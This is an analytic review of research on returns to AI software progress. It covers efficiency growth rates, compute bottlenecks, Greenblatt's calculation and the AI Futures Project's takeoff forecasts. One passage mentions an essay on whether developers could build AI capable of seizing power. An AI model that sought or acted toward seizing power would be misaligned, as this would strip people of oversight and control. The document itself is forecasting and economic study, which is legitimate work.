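Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more compute to train it, for example by training a small model for longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A price series corrected only for hardware may still include some of these reductions, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert the extra training compute from other uses.

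### A best guess of tenfold a year

Epoch AI's review estimates that current progress is much faster. Its best guess, which includes post-training, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year (2.30 log points), with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold (0.69 to 3.91). The newer studies in the review have central estimates from about threefold to twentyfold a year.

| What the estimate measures | Period | Log points a year | Interval |
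|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given performance, 231 models | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 0.58 to 1.85 (95%) |
| Gain at the largest scale, from retraining old designs | 2012–2023 | 0.80 | Not given |
| Part of that gain that does not depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | Not given |
| Training needed to match GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 0.94 | Not given |
| Data and model recipes at small scale | 2019–2025 | 0.63 | Not given |
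| Running cost at a fixed GPQA score, hardware removed | 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 0.43 to 1.91 (90%) |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | Current | 2.30 | 0.69 to 3.91 (80%) |

Epoch AI acknowledges in its review that the evidence is weak. The simplest method is to find models of similar ability and measure how quickly their training compute falls. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this comparison implies a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. More elaborate statistical methods avoid such results by assuming that every laboratory's software is equally good at any given time. Epoch AI accepts that this assumption is false, and cites an argument that correcting it could reduce one of the published growth estimates to as little as a ninth of its value.

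A rate of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that changes in design could explain so large a gain and attributes much of it to better data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But estimates of efficiency usually leave out the compute needed to train the larger model first.

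### Staff and compute at the laboratories

Most recent calculations measure research input with data from the leading companies. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 0.85 log points (2.3-fold) a year since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Epoch AI's headcounts for AI laboratories show growth of about 0.88 log points a year. Cunningham and colleagues report twofold to threefold annual growth at frontier companies between 2023 and 2025, or 0.69 to 1.10 log points.

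Compute has grown faster. OpenAI's spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.3 log points, and the world's total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.2 log points. A dollar also buys more computation each year, and if the 1.3-fold annual improvement in hardware from the price study applies to OpenAI, its physical compute grew by nearly 1.6 log points a year.

To combine the two inputs, economists weight each growth rate by the input's share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company that gets as much research as it can for its money will spend on each input in proportion to its effect, so that an input with two thirds of the budget raises research by about two thirds of a per cent when it grows by 1%. Tadepalli reports a calculation with about two thirds of spending on compute:

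0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Research input therefore grows about 35% faster when it includes compute than when it includes only staff. Much of this compute is an input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and the rest into experiments and other training runs.

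The staff figures include people in sales, law and other jobs that don't contribute to research, and companies rarely publish a breakdown. If those departments grew faster than the research teams, 0.85 is too high. The figures also leave out everyone who works outside the company, although companies use ideas from universities and from one another. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points, a quarter of the rate at OpenAI.

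The measured growth rates also omit the work of producing data, which matters more if data is responsible for most of the gains. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Laboratory headcounts exclude much of this labour, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of how fast such spending has grown.

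AI systems are the newest research input. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, a rate of more than nine log points a year. While the share was tiny, this growth hardly affected total research input. If AI for internal coding made up 5% of research spending, the same growth rate would by itself add nearly 0.5 log points a year to the growth of research input. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual share.

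The efficiency and staff figures also cover different periods. The best-known efficiency rate covers 2012 to 2023, whereas the staff figures mostly cover the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT. Dividing one by the other therefore compares progress in one period with effort in another. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar mismatch with the price data, which cover only part of the period in which staff numbers were growing.

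### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. It was the first long data series from inside a frontier company to be made public. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt a common measure of progress that they could base shared safety limits on.

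Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each successive piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI calculated it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%.

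*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

It would be a mistake to multiply the efficiency rate, or r, by seven. In the usual scaling law, loss depends on effective compute, the product of training efficiency A and physical training compute T:

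L = L₀ + k (A T)^(−a)

Here L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and k and a are constants. Rearranging the law in terms of growth rates gives

g_A + g_T = (proportional rate at which L − L₀ falls) / a

The slope of the loss curve therefore gives, at best, the sum of growth in efficiency and growth in compute. Separating the two requires knowing each model's training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues describe such data as scarce for models since 2024. A company that increased the compute in its largest training run tenfold within nine months would add about three log points a year to the sum without improving its software.

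The law suggests a substantial change. Each further reduction in loss takes proportionally more effective compute than the last, so the curve would flatten if effective compute grew at a steady rate. If the same law held throughout, a fall seven times as steep means that effective compute grew more than seven times as fast as before.

But the earlier pace may be a poor baseline. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, roughly the total drop on the slow line from 2022 to early 2026. This suggests that OpenAI's losses barely improved for much of the time between GPT-4 and early 2026. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the fall to 0.76 is about 0.06 a year, less than half the recent rate. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied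 two years of accumulated research and unused computing power in quick succession. If so, some of the progress visible in 2026 came from research done in 2024 and 2025.

Even a real jump in efficiency growth would not be enough to determine r, because research input was also growing faster. If both growth rates tripled, their ratio would stay the same. Dividing the new rate of progress by the old growth in staff is especially risky because the share of compute for AI coding rose 100-fold in the first half of 2026, around the time of the break in the loss curve. The simple ratio also assumes that both series have grown steadily, which is not true of a series with a sharp break.

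Loss can also miss progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in December and pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The gains from that stage can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

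Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of this progress is not reflected in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, about half of recent progress could have happened without any change in loss, and a software growth rate based only on the loss curve would miss that half.

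## Epoch AI's language-model estimates and Greenblatt's calculation

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models directly. Their two calculations differ mainly in how they count research effort. Counting published papers gives an r of 1.89, while counting OpenAI's staff and compute gives about 0.96. They then showed that a standard assumption about experiments would put both figures below one if hardware stayed fixed.

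### Published papers as the input

For the first calculation, Ho and Whitfill repeated the 2024 method for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. Their count for language models covers the papers that OpenAlex classifies under both natural language processing and deep learning.

The median estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09), below the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues obtained by counting authors. The median for reinforcement learning is above 1 but below that for language models.

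Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a probability of about 97% that r is above one for language models. But like the 2024 estimates, this figure depends heavily on the prior and on an uncertain rate of efficiency growth.

### OpenAI's staff and compute as the input

Much of the work of AI research consists of training models, and a count of papers does not measure that work directly. The second calculation therefore uses OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025:

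r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of efficiency, compute and staff, and ε is compute's weight in research input. With the growth rates described in the previous section, the result is

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The weight of 0.67 is the midpoint of two estimates of compute's share of research costs, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget. That budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. Ho and Whitfill also tried a definition of research costs that included equity but counted only research staff, and got about 75%. The choice of weight hardly matters at this stage, since the two ends of the range give an r of 0.99 and 0.93.

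The rate of efficiency growth affects r much more. The 95% interval for that rate from the study of 231 language models would give an r from 0.5 to 1.6. Epoch AI's later best guess of a tenfold gain each year would give 2.0.

Most of the gap between 1.89 and 0.96 comes from the different measures of research input. If both calculations used an efficiency growth rate of about 1.1, an r of 1.89 implies that the number of papers grew by roughly 0.6 log points a year, half as fast as OpenAI's combined staff and compute.

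### Why fixed hardware divides r by three

To allow for fixed hardware, Ho and Whitfill combine labour and compute using the Cobb-Douglas formula, as Davidson and Houlden do, but give labour a weight of one third instead of 0.5. If compute for experiments is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers therefore raises research input by only 26%. Progress then accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's weight, (1 − ε), exceeds one, so r has to exceed three.

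| Estimate | r before the adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, papers | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Language models, OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | 0.32 |

The adjusted 90% interval for the first row is 0.36 to 1.07, and the adjustment lowers the chance of acceleration from about 97% to about 7%. The value in the last row would reach one only if efficiency grew about thirtyfold a year, which is fast but within Epoch AI's later range for current progress.

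In all three figures, a doubling of training efficiency counts as one doubling of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden counted it as two, before they allowed for post-training. Counting it as two would double the adjusted figures to 1.26, 0.84 and 0.64. The two groups make fairly similar allowances for compute, since Davidson and Houlden's two reductions together multiply r by 0.42. The groups mainly disagree about the value of greater capability.

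Chan and colleagues later used Ho and Whitfill's unadjusted central estimates to project a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half, and discussed compute separately as a possible obstacle. With their parameters, dividing λ by three would make each doubling of software take about 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time.

### Closer substitutes and stricter complements

The factor of one third depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, which is a special case of a more general formula. The general formula adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other and equals one in the Cobb-Douglas case. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derived the conditions for runaway growth at different values of σ. The table restates these conditions in terms of r, assuming that compute initially supplies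 two thirds of research input.

| Compute and labour | σ | Weight of labour as AI researchers multiply | Condition for acceleration to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer substitutes | Above 1 | Rises towards 1 | r above 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | Stays at 1/3 | r above 3 |
| Stricter complements | Below 1 | Falls towards 0 | None, if ideas get harder to find |

If the inputs are substitutes, enough AI researchers can eventually make up for the shortage of compute, and the original threshold applies. If they are complements, research input approaches a ceiling however many researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if β were negative, meaning each improvement made the next easier to find. In that case a constant human workforce could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

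An estimate of r therefore settles little unless σ is at least one. Economists have measured σ in manufacturing and elsewhere, but it may be quite different in AI research.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett argued for a low σ. Erdil's earlier work had suggested that a software-only explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input. They thought this condition was probably false. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They inferred that experiments matter, but acknowledged that this pattern does not show how well labour could replace them.

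They had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from a study of American manufacturing, which put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. They argued that at this value, a software feedback loop would fizzle out before it improved efficiency tenfold. They also observed that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much research work without a dramatic acceleration. They called all this evidence low-quality, but concluded that a software-only explosion should be treated as unlikely by default.

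Their observation about automation is now dated. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss may also reflect some acceleration.

Davidson (2025) replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* by working out what a low σ would imply. If labour and compute start with equal weight, progress on fixed hardware can reach at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its current pace.

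| σ | Maximum pace, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

The manufacturing figure would thus mean that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only five- or sixfold. Davidson found a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. These researchers could have better ideas, run experiments more efficiently and optimize every part of the system, whereas a washing-machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities.

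This argument is sensitive to the starting weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a σ of 0.83 gives a maximum of about eight times the current pace instead of 32. Anyone who thinks that maximum is too low would have to assume a σ even closer to one.

Davidson also doubted that estimates from other industries apply. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Economists tend to find a higher σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful. This might take a human organization years, but fast-thinking AI systems only days or weeks.

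The argument most relevant to r is about what researchers need compute for. If experiments at a fixed level of capability are enough, the number that fixed hardware can run grows with A, as the number of researchers does. The threshold then returns to r = 1 for any value of σ. If experiments must stay close in size to the largest training runs, the number that fixed hardware can run does not grow with A, because a company can use the same efficiency gains to make its largest models more capable.

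Davidson rejected this second possibility, arguing that training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, yet progress had not slowed. One reader replied in the essay's online discussion that a single company could have kept up its number of experiments by spending more. A company that raises its budget for a model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the full run, by spending another $50 million.

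Another reader objected to the formula itself because compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour had grown by only three or four. If the two were strict complements, extra compute should have become nearly useless, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on it. Davidson agreed that this was strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute, but weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, whose number had changed much less.

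Davidson's best guess for σ was between 0.83 and one. The essay argues that bottlenecks in this range would barely slow progress until AI labour was about 100,000 times the human contribution. But acceleration could stop much sooner. At a σ of 0.83, with equal starting weights, labour's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2 by the time the workforce has grown a thousandfold. Progress would then keep accelerating despite diminishing returns only if r were above five, a very high value, compared with two at the start. If ideas had not become harder to find, progress at that point would be about ten times as fast as at the start.

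Overall, Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. An explosion here meant effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Davidson described the essay as "thrown together quickly".

### Two opposite answers from laboratory data

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with an estimate for AI companies. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs will use more compute per employee, and σ measures the size of this response.

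They fitted one version of the model with labour and raw compute as inputs, and another with labour and the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used in the company's training runs. The table gives σ with its standard error in brackets.

| Data used | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
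| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. The second version therefore rules out an explosion for any realistic r, while the first leaves the threshold at r = 1.

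The two versions lead to different interpretations of the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks as if they were substituting computing for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with extra staff.

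The data on research compute are too weak to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio never changed. But assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and the second version estimates the effect of that number. They warn that this result in particular "could be badly wrong".

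The first version has better data, but its headline estimate is less stable than it appears. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, yet the estimate falls below 1 when they calculate compute prices differently. When they use only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is above 1 by less than one standard error.

Nobody has since resolved the question. Chan and colleagues called the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed in September 2026. Tadepalli left experimental compute out of a model published in October, noting that this factor might prevent an explosion.

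### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had reached a more favourable figure in early 2025 by estimating the weight of compute differently. The calculation accompanied an essay by Greenblatt and Mallen on whether developers could build AI capable of seizing power without first using AI to massively expand chip production.

Greenblatt estimated that language-model algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while hardware grew about fourfold. The quality-adjusted workforce perhaps doubled each year, but to allow for duplicated effort, Greenblatt assumed that effective labour grew by a factor of only 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Based on guesses and some poll answers, Greenblatt also assumed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which gives exponents of 0.4 on compute and 0.6 on labour.

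Greenblatt calculated from these numbers that doubling labour would multiply algorithmic progress by about 2.3. This figure is not an r, and its threshold is two because the question was whether doubling labour more than doubles progress. Greenblatt also gave a lower figure of 1.56, for the case in which a tenth of the compute would make researchers three times slower, although the same formula appears to give about 2.0 for that case. With one figure above the threshold and one below, Greenblatt put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at roughly 50%, counting only acceleration that delivered about five years' worth of algorithmic progress beyond the existing trend.

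A reader then found a mistake in the method. It compared growth factors over a year instead of growth rates, so the answer depended on the unit of time. With half-yearly growth factors, the same data would give about 1.9 instead of 2.3, which is on the other side of the threshold. Greenblatt accepted the correction. The standard formula gives

r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 1.6) ≈ 1.5

Multiplying by labour's weight of 0.6 to allow for fixed hardware gives 0.9. Annual improvements of three- to fourfold give values from 0.8 to 1.0, so the corrected calculation suggests a slight slowdown.

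Greenblatt nevertheless became more confident in an explosion, moving to about 60%. The calculation had treated a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as roughly one doubling of AI labour. Davidson argued in the same discussion for counting it as about two doublings, to include gains in capability, which raises the result from 0.9 to 1.8.

The result differs from Ho and Whitfill's largely because labour's weight is 0.6 here and 0.33 in their adjustment. With a weight of 0.6, their estimate from papers would be 1.13 instead of 0.63. A company's budget is a more objective source than researchers' guesses about working with less compute, but it gives the right weights only if the company divides its money efficiently between compute and staff. Even then, those weights apply only to small changes around the current mix of inputs. Greenblatt's question about a tenfold cut in compute is closer to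 the large change expected in a software explosion, though an explosion would multiply labour instead of reducing compute.

### Flaws in the data and proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill criticized their own measures of research input. Research on language models borrows from other fields. For example, transformers commonly use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and draw heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language leaves out that work, but adding every vision paper would include many that contributed nothing to language models. Adding university research to OpenAI's inputs would probably raise r, because academic research seems to have grown more slowly.

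Ho and Whitfill's calculations also assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate, but they considered the evidence for this quite weak. Growth might already have accelerated with reasoning models. As in the 2024 estimates, the fitted values of λ exceed one. Ho and Whitfill called this unrealistic but hoped that the ratio of λ to β was still reasonably accurate.

They also had doubts about the Jones law. It sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would finish everything at once, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can achieve, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

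Ho and Whitfill concluded that further statistical work on existing data would add little, and that experiments would be more useful. They proposed three kinds:

- Researchers could vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much progress comes from data. Patel and Han did this at small scale in 2026. A large role for data might make an explosion less likely, unless AI systems could also produce and filter the data.
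- An organization could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. This would measure the weight of compute directly, without assuming that companies spend their money efficiently.
- Developers could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle.

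The last kind of experiment is the hardest for outsiders to run, because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

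## The AI Futures Project: a forecast built on research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses its current model on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group does not take r from past growth rates, but the model's published settings imply a number that serves the same role, which was about 0.79 at the end of 2025.

### Milestones instead of returns

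The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined AI systems taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence, all within 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The takeoff forecast behind the scenario was a list of milestones, starting with a superhuman coder. *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's later model, also describes the method used for this forecast. For each step between milestones, the group estimated how long the existing human staff would need without AI, and how many times faster AI would make research at each milestone. A simulation then raised the speed-up gradually between milestones. If people alone would need four years for a step and AI made research ten times as fast throughout, the step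 would take about five months.

The forecasters used the parameter r only to help fill in some of the human-only times. They worked it out backwards from their own guess for the first gap, so it is not independent evidence about returns. They used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. With hardware fixed, as the forecast assumed, each doubling of research speed would take 64% as long as the last if r is 2.77, or 78% if r is 1.56.

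A separate model predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive, but it left out diminishing returns. In this model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the Jones law this means β is zero, so r has no finite value. The forecasters had not noticed this assumption. Correcting it, and lowering their estimates of how much early AI systems help, delayed the predicted arrival in the median case by about two years.

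### How coding, compute and taste combine

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 uses the Jones law directly. Apart from a constant,

(1/S) dS/dt = S^(−β) × T × X

Here S is software efficiency, T is research taste and X is experiment throughput, roughly how much experimental work a company completes. As before, β measures how much harder software becomes to improve.

Throughput depends on coding labour and computing power. AI systems take over more coding tasks as effective compute grows, and people move to the tasks that remain. Coders working in parallel get in one another's way, so the model raises total coding labour to the power 0.5, which means that quadrupling the labour only doubles its contribution. Compute for experiments has an exponent of 0.65. The model combines the two with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, within the range that Davidson had favoured. Because this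 is below one, extra coding labour eventually stops helping if compute is fixed. The forecasters were very unsure where that limit lies, and their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

The AI Futures Model multiplies throughput as a whole by taste, and the possibility of an explosion depends on this choice. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, an elasticity below one rules out lasting acceleration on fixed hardware if ideas get harder to find. In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of compute does not cap the gain from better taste, because better taste makes every experiment more valuable.

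The model measures AI research taste against that of human researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies that value by about 1.5. AI taste rises by a constant number of standard deviations for each doubling of effective compute. The AI Futures Project based this slope on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures. It says that only some of the model's parameters are based on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

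### The value that plays the part of r

Let m be the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute. If hardware, and therefore X, stays fixed, taste grows in proportion to S^m. Substituting this into the equation gives

(1/S) dS/dt ∝ S^(m − β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, a condition that the group calls a taste-only singularity. The exponent m stands where λ stood in the simple software loop, so the equivalent of r is m/β. The median settings are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β:

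m/β = 0.248 / 0.315 ≈ 0.79

Each doubling of research speed then takes about 20% longer than the one before. The slowdown per doubling of software is smaller, about 5%, because one doubling of taste requires about four doublings of software.

The ratio is low because software improves taste slowly, not because returns to research effort are poor. With a β of 0.315, a doubling of cumulative research effort yields about 3.2 doublings of software, but taste improves so slowly that about four would be needed to sustain the loop. The 3.2 figure is higher than most estimates for AI software based on past growth, and the group itself calls its estimate of β fairly aggressive. The slower improvement in taste seems to explain most of the difference from the April 2025 forecast.

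Each simulation draws its parameters at random from their ranges. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, compared with a 58% chance of acceleration in Forethought's model. In 17% of simulations, each doubling takes less than 70% as long as the one before, which requires a ratio above roughly 2.1. If the ratio follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these two percentages imply a 90% interval of very roughly 0.1 to 4.5. This range is wider than Forethought's, which puts r between 0.4 and 3.6.

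A ratio below one also matters less in the AI Futures Model than in a model with fixed hardware, because computing power can grow and coding automation can continue. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because they allowed for AI speeding up chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

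### Three updates in 2026

The group revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The first two revisions mostly concerned how soon AI would automate coding.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation | Lifland's median | Change in the returns parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None among the listed changes |
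| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Lifland raised two taste parameters |

The April revision followed faster progress on METR's time horizon, the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) explained that the forecasters had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length required for full coding automation from three years to one.

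In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Anthropic's staff surveys had put the coding speed-up at 1.25 times, then at 4 times seven months later. A METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its sample was biased towards low figures. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

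In the same update, Lifland revised two estimates that affect the feedback loop because of a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research. He raised both the rate at which AI taste improves and the gap between top and median researchers. The AI Futures Project published both numbers for all three forecasters. The last column below shows the ratio each forecaster's numbers would imply, assuming that the December figure of 0.79 was based on Lifland's old values and that all three shared the other December settings.

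| Forecaster | Standard deviations of taste gained per year of progress at the 2025 pace | Value of a top researcher's experiments relative to a median researcher's | Implied m/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.13 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 1.19 |

The model's three authors may therefore disagree about whether research taste alone is enough for acceleration. The August version also began to simulate the training run needed before a company can use better software, which lowered the forecast chance of a very fast takeoff.

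### The 1.7-fold speed-up of November

The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. The chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's August distribution.

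All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

They extended the recent trend in research taste in a straight line and got July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the parameters. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028. They also ran the full model with its parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those simulations was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

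This evidence mainly concerns the starting point. A speed-up of 1.7 times indicates how much AI adds to research effort now, whereas m/β depends on how much more it will add as software improves and how fast ideas get harder to find. However, filtering for an early speed-up also favours high returns, partly because the authors assumed a correlation between fast progress in coding and fast progress in taste. In December, 35% of the simulations with a superhuman coder by 2027 had a stronger feedback loop than the median case of the April 2025 forecast, about twice the share among all simulations.

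The filter also relies on simulations that the forecasters had thought very unlikely. How often these simulations occur depends on the tails of distributions that came largely from judgement, and small changes to those tails could matter a great deal while hardly affecting the median. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had been wrong, considering both different parameters and changes to its structure, but reached no strong conclusion.

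Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the starting point from the returns more explicitly, finding strong evidence that full automation would come soon but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate on fixed hardware. A modest gain in capability had recently produced a large gain in research labour, which in the AI Futures Model would suggest a higher m or faster coding automation. Some of the faster progress also seemed to come from methods such as reinforcement learning making gains easier to find, which would suggest a lower β. Davidson updated only slightly on compute bottlenecks, because a twofold speed-up rules out the strictest versions but compute could still become a constraint later.

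### Disputes over the model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) was an early critique of the AI Futures Project's model, objecting to its 33 parameters and its extreme sensitivity to assumptions about time horizons. METR's alternative has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It keeps the Jones law but has no separate term for taste, and AI speeds up research only by taking over tasks so that people can concentrate on the rest. It still projects almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

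The August revision partly addresses this objection. Lifland and colleagues conceded that different beliefs about time horizons could lead to vastly different predictions, and were encouraged that the revenue and coding methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Agreement on when AI will automate coding is also weak evidence of how strong the feedback loop will be afterwards.

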